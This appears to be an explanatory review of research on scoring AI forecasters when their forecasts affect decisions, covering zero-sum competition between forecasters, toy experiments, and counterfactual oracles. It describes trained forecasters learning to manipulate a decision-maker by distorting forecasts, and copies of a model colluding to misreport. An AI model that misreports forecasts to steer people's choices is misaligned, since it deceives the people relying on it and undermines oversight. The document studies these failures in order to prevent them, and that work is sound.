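Now suppose two forecasters compete, and the unit believes the more favourable forecast for each option. If one says 95% and the other honestly says 20%, the unit gives extra care. The dishonest forecaster's expected score is worse by 0.75² = 0.56, and it loses that amount to the honest one. If both say 95%, the unit withholds care and both score zero. Either one could then gain 0.56 by switching to 20%, so it isn't stable for both to say 95%.

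Hudson's main theorem generalises this. If all the forecasters know the true probabilities and the decision-maker uses the most favourable forecast for each option, honest reporting is an *equilibrium*, meaning that no forecaster can gain by changing its report alone. In every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the best option and the forecasts for that option are accurate. A second theorem shows that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike and all forecasters alike, only this kind of zero-sum score guarantees this. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

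The options must be specific enough that a forecast can't affect how someone carries them out. In Hudson's example, a diner chooses a restaurant but not a dish, and a forecast that the meal will disappoint could lead the diner to order something cheap. Listing every dish at every restaurant as a separate option solves this but makes the list long. Hudson shows that a decision-maker can search it by repeatedly splitting it in half and comparing the halves, so 1,000 options take about ten comparisons.

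### What the toy experiments found

Hudson tested the method in a small artificial world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialised neural network determined the true probabilities. A simulated decision-maker with random preferences was more likely to take actions whose forecast outcomes it preferred. Hudson trained the forecasters with the logarithmic score, and the training step accounted for how each forecast changed the decision, so the ordinary method fully rewarded forecasters for their influence on it.

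With that method, forecasts for the action taken became very accurate. But average accuracy over all eight actions rose, then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's benefit stopped improving. The forecaster had learned to make actions that were hard to predict look worse than they were. With the zero-sum score, both kinds of accuracy and the decision-maker's benefit kept rising.

Hudson produced the competitor in two ways. The first used an identical copy of the model, which the training step treated as fixed. The second used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to get two slightly different forecasts from the same model. Both methods prevented the manipulation. In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate. Competing against an identical copy corrected them about as well as directly removing the credit for influence, and dropout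 corrected them faster and further.

Competing against an identical copy works because the two scores always cancel, so the model gains nothing by making an action more likely. Improving its forecast still raises its score relative to the fixed copy, and training follows that gradient. In effect, this is a stop-gradient on the decision. The dropout result is the stronger argument for competition, since it goes beyond what a stop-gradient achieved. But these results all come from a tiny environment with a known answer, and Hudson lists more realistic tests as a next step. In a LessWrong discussion, *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson also concedes that the method is hard to build into pretraining, where predictions have no effect on the text.

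### Unequal information, collusion and shared errors

The theorem depends on the forecasters knowing the same things. Suppose both know wind has a 40% chance of profit, but only one knows that solar has a 33% chance, while the other says 10%. If the better-informed forecaster is honest, the company chooses wind and both score zero. If it says 41% for solar, the company chooses solar. The forecaster's squared error is then about 0.006 and its competitor's is about 0.053, so it gains about 0.05 by steering the company to the worse option. A forecaster can therefore gain by steering the company towards an option its competitor misjudges.

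Two copies of one language model largely avoid this problem because they know nearly the same things, but they also tend to make the same mistakes. If both overestimate the benefit of checking by 20 points, their scores tie and their agreement falsely reassures the user. Training can correct the error once outcomes are available. During use, a developer who wants a warning of shared errors would have to compare the model with a different one, even though the two would have less similar information.

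Collusion is harder to assess. Because the scores always add up to zero, two forecasters can't both gain by agreeing to lie. But an agreement doesn't lower their combined score either, so two copies that preferred people to take a particular option could both misreport to favour it. Each might expect the other to go along because it reasons in the same way, whereas an equilibrium assumes that each forecaster treats the other's report as fixed.

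If the decision-maker averages the forecasts of three or more forecasters, one honest forecaster may be unable to move the average enough to expose the others. Although coordination can also undermine honesty, Hudson (2024), an earlier version of the paper, proves that the guarantee returns if groups of forecasters can coordinate, because all the others can then act together against a dishonest one.

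A competitor could also make gap scoring possible for events that happen only once, though this is an inference from the two methods. Suppose one forecaster publishes a report q, and a second sees it and makes a private forecast. The second can't affect the event, so its expected Brier score is highest when it reports f(q), the event's probability once q is published. That expected score is −f(q)(1 − f(q)), and subtracting it from the first forecaster's expected score leaves −(q − f(q))², the negative of the squared gap. The second forecaster needs to know how people react to forecasts. If it merely copies the published number, the two scores are always equal and the first forecaster has no incentive to choose one report over another.

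### Forecasts that nobody reads

A developer can score a forecast only when it has no influence on the outcome, instead of correcting for that influence. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, apply this idea to an *oracle*, an AI that only answers questions. A mechanism randomly erases some of the oracle's answers before anyone sees them, and the oracle earns a score only for erased answers. This *counterfactual oracle* therefore chooses each answer as if nobody would ever read it. An ordinary proper scoring rule then rewards honest reports, because an erased answer can't change the outcome. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the erasures occur only in the world model that the AI uses for planning, so users never lose an answer.

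The resulting forecast describes what would happen if nobody read it. This makes it useful as a warning. If it predicts many Covid-19 cases, governments can see what will happen if they do nothing and then act to prevent it. The forecast is less useful to someone who needs a number that stays true after they read it. Like the climber's 70%, it meets the prior-belief standard of honesty but not the fixed-point standard.

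In a LessWrong discussion of the *Oracle paper*, Armstrong considers a user who keeps asking the same question after each answer is erased unread. An oracle that assumes all its answers will be erased bases its forecasts on a very unlikely world in which the user is very frustrated. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* adds that the safety of such designs depends on which imagined world the developer chooses, how the model represents it internally, and how several oracles interact.

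A developer can prevent a language model's stated confidence in its own work from affecting that work. Software could show the number to the user but delete it from the text before the model continues, or block the later computation from using it. The response function would then be flat, meaning that the chance of being correct would not depend on the number stated. Even a policy gradient on the Brier score would then reward the honest report, with or without a correctness bonus. The developer would have to do this in use as well as in training, since otherwise the number could again change the work it describes.

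This is probably the simplest repair for confidence stated early, though that is an inference none of these works tests. The model could still hint at its confidence in the text before the number, and software that deletes only the number would leave the hint. Hiding the number also removes any benefit the model gets from seeing it. If writing "30%" would have prompted the model to check its answer, it now has to decide to check without seeing what it wrote.
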